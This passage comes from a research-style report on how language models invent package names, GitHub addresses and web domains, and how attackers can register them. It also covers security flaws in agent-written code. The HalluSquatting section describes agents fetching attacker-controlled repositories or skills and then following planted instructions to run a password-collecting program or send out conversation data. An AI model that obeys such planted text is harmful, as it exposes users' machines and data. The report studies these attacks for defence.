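| Retraining on valid answers | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three together | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Retraining worked best by far, but it made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a standard test of whether generated code works, DeepSeek Coder's score fell from 51.4% to 25.3% and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Self-checking did not have this drawback, but how well it worked depended on the model. In a separate test, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder could tell their own invented names from real ones more than 75% of the time, while CodeLlama tended to classify almost any name as valid and so rarely found anything to correct.

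A newer method has a weakness similar to that of the registry check. In 2026 Spracklen and a partly different group trained models to unlearn invented names, using the registry to decide which names were invented. According to Churilov, they acknowledge that an attacker who registers an invented name before the training can get it labelled as real, so that the training treats the malicious package as a correct answer.

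### The same prompts in 2026

In April 2026 Churilov, an independent researcher, ran the 2024 prompts on five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of their answers contained at least one invented package. These figures come from the November 2026 version of the study, which replaces the figures in all earlier versions.

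| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both languages | Both, in the earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 4.62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 5.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 5.80% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 5.89% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 6.10% |

The earlier versions gave rates about a quarter higher than these because they counted many correct names as inventions. The largest group was import names, which can differ from package names. A program that looked for a package called bs4, for example, could mistake a correct line of code importing bs4 for an invention. The earlier versions also used old package lists, which lacked packages that had appeared by the time of the experiment. Other supposed inventions were strings that no registry would accept as a name. For Claude Haiku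 4.5, Churilov removed 189 mentions of import names, 51 of packages missing from the old lists and 44 of invalid strings. Another dozen were spelling variants or impossible to settle, which left 1,098 of the original 1,394 mentions.

For the new version, Churilov checked every remaining name against the live registries using two methods, in two rounds on successive days in November. A name counted as invented only if no package had that name when the model wrote it. Otherwise, the check would have missed a name that a model invented in April and someone registered in June.

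The best model of 2026 was no better than the best of 2024, although the gap between open and commercial models had closed. The comparison is only approximate because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking the models, whereas Churilov took them from install commands and import lines. This difference in method may also affect the comparison between languages. In 2024 the models invented more JavaScript packages than Python ones, and in 2026 all five models invented more Python packages. Churilov thinks this change is real because it remained after the correction for import names. But that correction covered only about 1,157 common names, so some correct Python code probably still counts as invention.

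The study has other limits. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the newer models' training data, which would make the rates look too low. GPT-5.4-mini, which ran at its lowest reasoning setting, produced no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Smaller open models, which many people run on their own computers, may still be as unreliable as those of 2024. All five models also belong to earlier generations than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

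Perhaps the most important limitation is that the models answered from memory. Churilov did not test agents that can search the web or a package registry before they write code, and acknowledges that searching could eliminate the invented names. The 3.6–5.0% range is therefore a poor estimate of how often a current coding agent would try to install a package that doesn't exist.

### Names that several models share

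In 2024, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one of the 16 models. An attacker who registered one of these would reach only that model's users. Churilov looked for names that could reach more people and found 104 that all five models had invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Earlier versions of the study reported 127, which was a miscount, because the uncorrected data contained 139. The corrections removed 35 of these names, 26 of which came only from correct import lines.

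These 104 names make up less than 5% of the distinct names the five models invented, but they account for 2,699 mentions, or about 42% of the total if one adds up the study's counts for each model. Registries could therefore do a lot of good by blocking a short list of names, if other prompts produce a similar concentration.

An outsider cannot register all of these names. Four of the npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to an existing organisation, so only that organisation can publish under them. Socket, a security company that monitors packages, judged the other 12 open to registration. PyPI's security team reported that the registry's rules left 41 names from the earlier, longer list open, but did not say which. The number of shared names an attacker could use is therefore unknown, though it is smaller than 104.

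Churilov suggests two reasons why competing companies' models make the same mistakes. One is that the companies train their models on much of the same public text, including tutorials that call a package by an informal name. The other is that models extend naming conventions too far. For example, the programming framework Ember contains modules whose names look like npm package names, but it ships them only inside its main package. If these explanations are right, improving one company's model wouldn't make a shared name harmless, because other companies' models would still suggest it.

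### Do attackers use invented names?

Someone who publishes a package under an invented name can expect downloads. Spracklen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a researcher named Lanyado published such a package and other projects came to depend on it. Spracklen's team decided not to repeat the experiment because it would have misled people and wasted the registry's resources.

Churilov checked how many of the package names that the models invented in April had been registered by November. Of 2,282 names, 25 had been, or about 1%. One of the 25 contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and one of these had a note from its publisher describing it as a reservation. The other 22 contained files that the study did not inspect, so some may be malicious and others ordinary. The study also did not compare these names with plausible names that models do not invent. Developers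 often register sensible names, so some of the 25 might have been registered even if language models had never existed.

An accident allowed Churilov to test whether publishing a list of invented names encourages attackers. On April 29, 2026, Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket. The next day the full list went into the study's public code repository by mistake, where it remained accessible until November 7. If publication had attracted attackers, people should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones. The main comparison used names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched by length and frequency. In this comparison, people had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones.

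This result does not show that such lists are safe to publish. It rules out an increase of more than about 2.5 percentage points in the chance of registration, but that chance could have doubled from 1% to 2% without the study detecting it. Few people may have seen the list. One public archive that contained it recorded only 20 downloads, and only one outsider made a public copy of the repository.

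The models in the study also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the malicious packages with placeholders before the experiment, and ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone. Churilov calls such names natural targets because models keep suggesting them after a registry has removed the malware. The thirteen on npm seem to be less natural targets, since Socket judged a name that held one of these placeholders to be unavailable to outsiders. The overlap does not show that the original attackers consulted a model. They may have picked the names for other reasons, and the models may have learned them from the packages or from reports about the malware.

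### The npm campaign of August 2026

In August 2026, slopsquatting seemed to have arrived on a large scale. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* described 788 packages that installed remote-control software on Windows, Mac and Linux computers, and suggested that AI had supplied the packages' names. The Hacker News (2026) repeated the suggestion. Loupia (2026) presented it as fact in the headline of an article on the French site Clubic, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*.

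The original post was more tentative than its title. It said the names "appear to" be slopsquatted or randomly generated, and it reported no test in which a model had produced any of them. A second analysis, Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026), did not mention hallucination and said the attackers seemed to build many of the names by combining a few recurring terms with other words.

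CloudSEK (2026), a security company, traced 993 packages and concluded that their names were copied from private packages at T-Bank, a Russian financial group formerly called Tinkoff. Of these names, 850 began with prefixes that CloudSEK linked to the bank. Most of the others were general banking terms, and only seven pointed to anyone else. Some names included the addresses of internal services, which are too specific to guess. CloudSEK therefore believes that the attackers had a real inventory of the bank's systems, perhaps from a leaked file or a former employee.

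The malware's behavior supports this reading. Before contacting the attackers' servers, it looked for the bank's internal software store and continued only if the store responded. Two entries in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, also point to the bank. In *MAL-2026-12256* (2026), Amazon's scanning service assesses that one package's name indicates "a targeted supply-chain intrusion". *MAL-2026-12261* (2026) describes another package as consistent with an attempt to reach the bank's build systems.

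The technique is called dependency confusion. Large companies keep private packages in their own internal registries, and a badly configured package manager may look for the same names in the public one. An attacker who learns a private name can publish malware under it on npm and wait for the company's computers to fetch the wrong copy. Microsoft (2026) had described a smaller campaign of this kind, with 33 packages, in May. Most of the names in the August campaign were copies of names already in use inside one company, not plausible guesses, and they were not names that models are known to invent. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack had succeeded.

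A company that mistakes slopsquatting for dependency confusion could choose the wrong defense. T-Bank can prevent dependency confusion by configuring its package managers never to look for private package names in a public registry. That setting does not stop slopsquatting, because the developer wants a public package but has the wrong name for it.

An earlier campaign, PhantomRaven, discovered by researchers at the security firm Koi, may fit the label better. *PhantomRaven Attack Exploits NPM's Unchecked HTTP URL Dependency Feature* (2025) reports that the attackers took advantage of package names that models invent. If so, criminals were already using the method in 2025. The August reports are a good reason to test such names on several models before accepting the claim.

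### How one invented name reached 237 repositories

*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) describes the best-documented case of an invented package name in circulation, which involved no criminals. Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, was searching public code for commands that run packages nobody had ever published. He repeatedly found the name react-codeshift, and he came to own the npm package with that name. He concluded that a model had merged the names of two real tools for updating old code, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

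He traced every copy to a single change on October 17, 2025, that added 47 skill files to a public code repository. Skill files are text instructions that an agent follows for a certain kind of task. A model had written these, and apparently nobody had reviewed them. At least two told the agent to run react-codeshift with npx, a command that downloads an npm package and immediately runs it.

Other developers then copied the files. About a hundred copies of the repository kept the instruction in the same place, one user put it into more than 30 projects, and someone translated it into Japanese. By January 14, 2026, when Eriksen registered the name, it had reached 237 repositories, none of them widely used.

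Eriksen published a harmless package and watched the download counts. A new package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from security scanners and services that copy the registry, and then none if nobody uses it. This one had about 74 on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents carrying out the instruction. Download counts don't show who ran a command, so some may have come from people who followed the file by hand or were curious. Either way, someone or something was still trying to run a program that had never existed. The package remains a harmless placeholder.

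As far as Eriksen could tell, a model invented the name once and it then spread by copying, so this case doesn't depend on how often models invent names. Even an agent that never invents package names could have run the command, because the name was in its instructions. npx does ask for confirmation before it downloads something new, but according to Eriksen agents approve the request, as most people would. Searching npm for react-codeshift first would have helped only until January 14. After that, the search would have found a package.

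## What happens when an agent fetches an invented address on its own?

A programmer who copies an install command from a chat can read the package name before running it, but an agent that writes the same command runs it itself. Agents look up packages programmatically, as *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) notes, so nobody sees the name and notices that it looks wrong.

Web addresses raise the same problem. People often ask an agent to download a project or check a supplier's website without giving the address, so the model has to supply an exact one. If the model hasn't learned the address and doesn't search for it, it writes a plausible one, and the surrounding software fetches whatever is there.

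A wrong fetch can therefore lead to prompt injection, in which a model obeys commands hidden in the text it reads. According to Ars Technica's *Hackers can use 9 of the most popular AI tools* (2026), most attackers who use prompt injection have had to send the text to each victim, for example in an email or a calendar invitation, which limits the scale of the attack. An attacker who owns an address that models invent doesn't have to send anything, because the agents fetch the page themselves, and one page can reach every agent that makes the same mistake.

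Before the idea was tested, *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) listed invented web domains and invented accounts on GitHub, the code-sharing site, among the risks of model-written code. In that scenario, a developer still has to use the code.

### Guessing a project's owner

The address of a project, or repository, on GitHub consists of the owner's name and the project's name. Users tend to remember only the project's name, which often has no connection with the owner's. When a user asks an agent to clone (download a copy of) a project, the model therefore often has to fill in the owner's name.

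Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, measured how often models name the wrong owner of a GitHub project. They took ten projects from GitHub's trending list in 2025 and five famous ones from 2013 to 2018. They gave six models, without a search tool, each project's name but not its owner and asked for a command to clone it, 100 times per model and project. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of the answers about recent projects and 0.9% of those about old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never gave the right owner.

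The researchers think the gap comes from the models' training data. The only recent projects that a model got right were older than that model's training cutoff. If the researchers are right, newer models will get the projects of 2025 right but will have the same trouble with projects that become popular after their own training ends. People are especially likely to ask for those projects because they are new and popular.

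Far fewer than 92% of these answers would be useful to an attacker. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the model named an owner who did not exist on GitHub, so anyone could have opened an account under that name. Many others named a real but unrelated user, whose name an attacker cannot take, or gave a placeholder such as "username". The answers also varied. In 26 of the 60 pairings, a single address made up more than half of the answers. At the other extreme, one model gave 91 different addresses for the same project.

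### From a wrong address to a command

Spira and colleagues call the attack HalluSquatting. To test the whole sequence, they registered an address that models often produced for one popular project and put a copy of the real project there. They then asked six coding assistants to clone the project by name, 20 times per setting, and counted how often the assistants fetched their copy.

The researchers then tested whether an assistant would follow commands in the files it had downloaded. Some of these files led the assistant to run a program that collected fake passwords the researchers had left on the machine. Others contained instructions to use the assistant's own tools for something the user had not asked for, such as sending out a summary of the conversation. Some assistants read the downloaded instructions immediately, while others read them only after the user asked an ordinary question,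 such as how to run the project.

The researchers also tested three personal assistants, OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, which install skill files from a public marketplace called ClawHub. The user asks for a skill by its title, and the assistant has to convert the title into the skill's exact identifier on ClawHub. The researchers ran ten trials in each of these settings.

| Assistant (model) | Fetched the researchers' version | Whole attack, running a program | Whole attack, misusing the agent's tools |
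|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 7 of 20 | 25% | not tested |
| Cursor (GPT-5.2 Codex) | 7 of 20 | not tested | 20% |
| Cursor CLI (Grok Code) | 17 of 20 | 30% | not tested |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5) | 10 of 20 | 20% | 35% |
| Windsurf (SWE-1.5) | 20 of 20 | 65% | not tested |
| Copilot Chat (GPT-4.1) | 7 of 20 | 35% | not tested |
| Cline (KAT-Coder-Pro V1) | 11 of 20 | 45% | not tested |
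| OpenClaw (GPT-5.4 Codex) | 10 of 10 | 40% | 100% |
| OpenClaw (Claude Opus 4.6) | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 10 of 10 each | 100% each | 100% each |

The whole attack succeeded in 20–65% of trials with the coding assistants and 40–100% with the personal assistants. Fetching the wrong files did not always lead to harm. Cursor CLI fetched the researchers' copy 17 times but ran the program only six times. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex inspected the program first and sometimes refused to run it. None of the coding assistants refused because of the files' contents, even when these included a crude command openly addressed to AI agents.

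These percentages are rough. With 20 trials, a measured rate of 20% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%, and ten successes in ten trials could reflect a true rate as low as about 70%. All the coding assistants were tested on the same project. In a broader test, OpenClaw with Sonnet 4.6 produced unregistered identifiers for 127 of 140 requests, but the researchers had picked the 14 skills because their titles seemed likely to cause this error, so the rate for an ordinary skill is probably lower. Newer models have also replaced most of those in the table.

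The attacks were also staged. According to the paper's ethics statement, the public copies were harmless, and the researchers added the harmful commands only after downloading the files to their own machines. (According to the description of the GitHub test, however, they briefly put the commands in the online copy.) Keeping the harmful files offline protected other users, but it left the malware scanners at GitHub and ClawHub with no harmful files to detect. As a result, the overall rates for the personal assistants also combine two separate measurements, how often the assistant fetched the wrong skill and how often it obeyed a harmful one. The botnet in the paper's title, a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control, is a prediction, and nobody built one.

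### Agents inside real companies

In a field test in August 2026, researchers at an Israeli start-up examined 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, large technology firms and other big companies. Many of these sites have a file called llms.txt, with instructions for AI agents on how to use the site. On 120 sites, the file pointed to a package or domain that nobody had registered. Ars Technica (2026) reported 227 install commands for unowned code.

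The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that did nothing but contact their server. Schneier (2026) quotes the results in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*. A Fortune 500 company's machine made contact within an hour, and a few dozen more contacts followed from other large companies and start-ups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. This is firmer evidence than Eriksen had for react-codeshift, where he could only infer from download counts that agents were responsible.

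The agents in this test found the bad names in the companies' own files, so they did not have to invent any. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, renamed packages and documentation written by a hallucinating model as possible reasons the names were there. The test therefore shows that agents in real companies install unvetted software based on a name, but it does not measure how often they invent the name themselves.

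### Searching before fetching

Spira and colleagues found that searching the web before the download removes most of the errors. They gave Cursor CLI 1,500 requests, varying the wording, model and project, and 1,381 produced a usable address.

| | Right project | Wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searched first (939 runs) | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| Agent did not search (442 runs) | 0.9% | 99.1% |

The agent chose when to search, so the runs with a search may have differed from those without one in other ways. But models with no search tool had almost the same error rate as the runs without a search, so the search is by far the most likely reason for the difference. A search for a popular project will usually find the real address even after an attacker has registered the invented one, whereas a check that the address exists would no longer catch the error.

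The difficulty is getting the agent to search. Gemini CLI searched in only about 15% of its runs on the recent projects, and 82% of the usable addresses it produced were wrong. In Cursor CLI, on the same ten projects, four of the six models searched in 59–99% of runs, with error rates of 1.5% to 8%. Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors in 155 usable runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31% of runs, and it was right every time it searched and wrong every other time.

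Small changes in the user's wording also affected how often the models searched. When told to clone the main test project, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 95% of trials and Sonnet 4.5 in none. When asked to print a command for cloning it, Gemini searched in 10% and Sonnet in 80%. A user can't be expected to know which wording works with which model, so Spira and colleagues recommend that developers build the search into the software that fetches files, where it would run regardless of what the model does.

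Requiring a search would still leave some errors. One of the five projects in this experiment shared its name with other projects, and Gemini 3 Flash chose the wrong address in about half of its trials even though it searched every time. Some ClawHub skills did not appear among the marketplace's first ten results when searched for.

Spira and colleagues also suggest that platforms reserve the names that models are likely to invent, or stop new owners from reusing an existing project's name. Reserving names seems feasible for popular projects, but a ban on reuse would be hard to introduce on GitHub, where developers routinely keep their own copies of other people's projects under the original name.

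### How the companies responded

The researchers reported their findings to the companies involved and received replies between February and May 2026. Most declined to treat the problem as a security flaw in their own product.

GitHub replied that creating a repository under an unclaimed name is expected behaviour, and it attributed the risk to models and the agents that trust them. Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excludes hallucinations. The company added that the agents were other firms' products. OpenAI and xAI also ruled the report out of scope for their bounty programs. The makers of the agents attributed the risk to users. Cursor compared the attack to asking an agent to clone an untrusted repository, and OpenClaw said the attack depended on a trusted operator installing the attacker's skill.

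Neither description quite fits, because in the tests the user asked for a well-known project or skill and the agent chose the untrusted one. The refusals are easier to defend as statements about which company should fix which part of the problem. GitHub can't control what a model writes, and a model company can't control whether another firm's agent searches first. But if every company is right about its own part, none of them is responsible for what happens when their products are used together.

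A few companies were more receptive. Google passed the report to a product team as a bug, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other guardrails. ClawHub agreed that invented identifiers are a risk, but said its automated reviews would stop a malicious skill even under a well-chosen name. It also said it was considering reserving risky names and requiring a search before installation. Spira and colleagues are sceptical of such reviews, citing other researchers who got past them and a count of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. NanoClaw replied that it runs each agent in an isolated container for this reason. The container would not prevent a wrong fetch, but NanoClaw said the attack could reach only what was inside.

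### Invented web domains

The accounts agent that looks for Norwell Paper's website faces the same problem on the open web. The consequences depend on which part of the address the model gets wrong. If it invents a page on Norwell's real site, the visit fails, and no outsider can put anything there. Norwell normally also controls any invented subdomain, the part in front of the main domain. If the model invents the main domain, anyone can register it for a few dollars.

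The largest study of such domains is *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 put 685,339 queries about 913 brands to two small, inexpensive models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million different addresses. Security databases flagged 13,229 of these (0.6%) as malicious, mostly for spreading malware. Another 809,455 (37%) did not exist, and from these Unit 42 identified about 250,000 unregistered domains.

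Many invented addresses, like many invented package names, seem to be the model's best guess. At the setting that makes a model choose its most likely words, 35% of the addresses did not exist, compared with 43% at the most random setting, so randomness does not explain most of the inventions.

The study is much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary user would receive a bad address, because Unit 42 wrote its queries to provoke invented ones, for instance by assuming that a brand has a service it may not have. An address on a security blocklist also isn't necessarily invented, since a model can repeat a real one from its training data.

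The figure of 250,000 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Unit 42 reports that the main domain was unregistered in only 10.8% of the nonexistent addresses, or about 87,630, and that the others used existing domains. Those 87,630 addresses can't contain 250,000 different domains. Perhaps Unit 42 put some invented subdomains of unregistered domains in the wrong category. It hasn't explained the difference, so the number of domains open to an attacker could be well under 100,000.

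Some of these domains may also have been real once. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) both study the web addresses that models cite. They look up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and count it as invented only if the archive has no copy. This method wrongly counts a real page as invented if the archive missed it. The distinction matters less for security, because an attacker can register an expired domain as easily as an invented one.

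### Did the attacker use a model's suggestion?

Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watchlist to see who would register them. On March 8, 2026, both models produced addresses on a domain that resembled the online marketplace of a national postal service, 13 times in all and at every randomness setting. On March 31 an attacker registered the domain and used a copy of the marketplace to steal card details and identity documents. Unit 42 noticed the same day.

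Files on the attacker's server showed that the attacker had built the fake shop with an AI coding assistant. Unit 42 concludes that its researchers and the attacker reached the domain "via the same mechanism", a model's prediction of a likely name. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the logs Unit 42 describes show the assistant copying the real shop and writing the software behind the fake one, not suggesting a domain. Criminals were combining brand names with plausible extra words long before language models existed, and a model trained on human writing will tend to produce the same combinations.

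Another of Unit 42's cases makes coincidence look more likely. On April 1, 2025, an attacker registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates, and Unit 42's models produced the same domain 11 months later. As Unit 42 says, this confirms that such names are predictable, but the attacker may not have needed a model to come up with one. The case also undercuts Unit 42's argument that its two models could not have learned the malicious domains from training data because both models came out before anyone registered the domains. One of the models came out in June 2025, two months after the attacker registered this domain.

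A watchlist of 250,000 plausible domains for 913 well-known brands will include some future phishing sites by chance, and Unit 42 describes only six cases in detail. To show that attackers choose domains because models produce them, Unit 42 would have to compare its watchlist with equally plausible domains that models do not produce, much as Churilov compared published package names with unpublished ones. If attackers registered the watchlist domains more often, model output would be a likely reason.

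Unit 42 has not reported an agent acting on its own on any of these domains. The fake marketplace, a fake postal app and the imitation betting and banking sites were all aimed at people, who could have arrived through an ordinary link in a message. Unit 42 argues that agents are the more serious target because they may act on a page without anyone making a decision, and the HalluSquatting tests support that.

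Palo Alto Networks sells web filters and protection for agents, and the article recommends several of its products by name. This is one reason for caution about the article's claim that finding invented domains in advance is the only defence that addresses the cause of the problem. Another is that searching before fetching removed most of the errors on GitHub. The watchlist could still be useful even if every match is a coincidence. It identified the fake marketplace's domain 23 days before the attacker bought it, and an agent that opened the address on April 1 would have reached the attacker's page regardless of how the attacker chose the name.

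## What security flaws does mistaken reasoning leave in generated code?

A flaw in generated code stays in the program after the model has finished, and anyone who can reach the program may be able to exploit it. An invented package name or web address, by contrast, does harm only while a model or a file keeps supplying it.

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a page where suppliers can log in and view their invoices. The agent writes a page that checks for a valid login, reads the invoice number from the page's address and displays that invoice. The page passes all the developer's tests. It rejects visitors who haven't logged in, shows Norwell Paper its own invoice 4017 and reports an error for a number that doesn't exist. But if Norwell Paper's bookkeeper changes 4017 to 4018 in the address, the page displays an invoice from Norwell Packaging, because the code never checks that the invoice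 belongs to the supplier who has logged in.

The developer tested the page's intended functions but not what it should refuse to do. A person would probably infer from the words "their invoices" that suppliers mustn't see each other's invoices, but the request doesn't state this rule and no test covers it.

The model may have hallucinated, writing in its reasoning trace that another part of the program checks ownership. It may instead have never considered ownership, or have reproduced a common pattern from its training data. The finished page is the same in each case. Most evidence on insecure code comes from running or scanning the finished program, so it shows how often models leave flaws but not how many of those flaws began with a false statement.

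### From Copilot to coding agents

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic study of this question. They tested GitHub Copilot, an early tool that suggested code as a programmer typed. They wrote 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious continuation could introduce a known weakness, and asked for up to 25 continuations of each. They checked the results for only that weakness, using a scanning program, or by hand where the scanner couldn't detect it. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. They did not test whether the programs worked or whether anyone could exploit the flaws.

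Later benchmarks run the generated code and test separately whether it works and whether it is secure. *BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks, one for each pairing of 28 small web applications with 14 programming frameworks. For a calculator application, a functional test sends a sum, while a security test sends code instead to see whether the server runs it. Exploits succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly.

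*BaxBench* tests web applications written from scratch, but programmers usually add to existing software. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark for that kind of work. "Vibe coding" means describing what the software should do and accepting an agent's code with little review. The researchers searched the history of real Python projects for features that people had first written insecurely and later fixed. They removed each feature, had an agent rebuild it from a description of its function, and ran the project's functional tests along with security tests based on the fix. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet did best on the functional tests. Of the 186 tasks, it produced working code for 57%, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

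One of the agent's failures was in the password-checking code of the web framework Django. For accounts without a usable password, the agent's code returned an answer immediately, while the secure version runs a fake check that takes the usual time. An outsider could time the responses to learn which usernames exist. Functional tests don't detect this flaw because the code returns the right answer every time.

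### Scores in 2026

Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, runs many newer models on tasks from SusVibes. The highest security score in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24.0% in April 2026. By September it was 37.4%, as Compagna (2026) reports in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*. The table combines those results with those in Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

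| Model | Code works | Code works and is secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 67% |

The last figure was 79% for Claude 4 Sonnet in the original study, so newer models do seem to write safer code as well as more code that works. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Endor Labs uses a somewhat different set of tasks and has revised its scoring. Endor Labs also estimates an uncertainty of 2 to 3 percentage points in its scores, so the order of the top two models could be due to chance, especially since Compagna's two articles give Fable 5.1 slightly different security scores (37.4% and 36.9%).

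A more serious complication is that the fixes are public, so a model that has seen one can reproduce it from memory without recognising the danger. Endor Labs tries to detect such cases and counts them as failures, which lowered Opus 5's security score from 46.4% to 32.4%. Some agents also look up the original fix. *SecureVibe* (2026), a paper on training models to write more secure code, reports that its agent frequently searched for the fix online and had to be forbidden from doing so.

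The broadest of these tests is *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026). It builds 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages, with three requests for each vulnerability: one for a function, one for a whole file and one for a larger part of the project. The requests never mention security, and the agents have no internet access. The security tests attack the running program. Six agents produced working code for 74–91% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 16–25%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest security score, even though Anthropic's safety filters blocked some of its attempts.

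On 252 of the 450 tasks, more than half, all six agents failed. Success on one version of a task is also a poor predictor of success on the others, since even the best agent avoided the same vulnerability at all three sizes in only 12% of cases. Surprisingly, larger assignments did not lead to less secure code. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure and repeat the original mistake, while an agent writing a whole module can design the checks itself.

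The researchers chose tasks where a known danger was present, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult ones, so these scores don't measure how much of all generated code is insecure. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, asked two agents to build an ordinary web application with logins and file uploads, left the security choices open, and ran 33 exploit tests on the results. The applications passed 92–96% of the tests when the agents used the FastAPI framework and 73–75% when they used Next.js. The choice of framework mattered more than the choice of agent. An attacker needs only one opening, and an application that passes three-quarters of the tests still fails about eight of them.

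Jha et al. (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, criticize most benchmarks for testing single turns and overlooking repeated sessions and multi-step attacks. The tasks in SusVibes and Wu et al. let an agent work through many steps, but each task ends with one finished piece of code, so they can't show whether a program becomes safer or less safe as an agent keeps changing it for months.

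### Reminders and reasoning

The requests usually don't mention security, so an obvious remedy is to ask for it. Wu and colleagues repeated their test on four models, adding one sentence that asked for secure code without any plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Works and is secure, no reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder | Works, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 87.6% |
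| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 70.4% |

For three of the models, the sentence greatly improved security with almost no loss of function. These models could evidently avoid many of the flaws but did not do so unprompted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained almost nothing, and even GPT-5.6 Sol still failed on more than half the tasks.

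Zhao and colleagues had found much less benefit with Claude 4 Sonnet. Their ordinary prompt already contained a general reminder. When they also named the exact type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to predict the likely weaknesses itself, the share was 14.5%, but working solutions fell from 57% to 50%. The agent listed about seven types per task but still missed many of the right ones. A reminder probably helps 2026 models more because they have more knowledge to draw on.

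Detailed requirements may help more than a general warning. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) ran the *BaxBench* applications with and without a list of relevant security requirements. When the model received the task directly, exploits succeeded against 9 of 23 programs without the list and 3 of 18 with it. Chance could explain a difference that small, but two further runs with agents showed a difference in the same direction.

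It is less clear whether more reasoning helps. In *BaxBench*, a general reminder made reasoning models' code more secure but hardly affected the other models, which suggests that a model can use its reasoning trace to think through possible attacks when prompted. Taking more steps does not seem to be enough. Of the six agents Wu and colleagues tested, Fable 5 produced the most secure code and took the fewest steps, about half as many as three of the others. For a given model, secure and insecure solutions usually took about the same number of steps. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, however, because none varied how long the same model reasoned about the same task.

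### Which checks go missing

The agents' success depended heavily on the type of flaw. Wu and colleagues found that, across all six agents, code both worked and was secure in 34% of attempts at tasks involving memory safety, such as not writing past the end of a list. The rate was 18% for access control, the category that includes the invoice page, 2.4% for tasks where the program had to refuse to contact certain addresses, and 0.7% for tasks where it had to withhold information.

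A careful programmer writes a memory check because the code shows that one is needed, but nothing in the code for an invoice page shows which supplier may read which invoice. That depends on how the company does business. Wu and colleagues conclude that current agents produce secure code as a by-product of writing it well, without anticipating how people will use or attack it. The reminder barely improved results in the last two categories, which supports this explanation.

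Models can sometimes infer the missing rule. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, once had a flaw that let anyone on the network read its error log, which could contain sensitive data. According to Compagna, Fable 5.1 was the only model to avoid the flaw when asked to rebuild that feature. Before writing anything, it read the project's login code and found that the simplest way to serve the log would bypass the login check.

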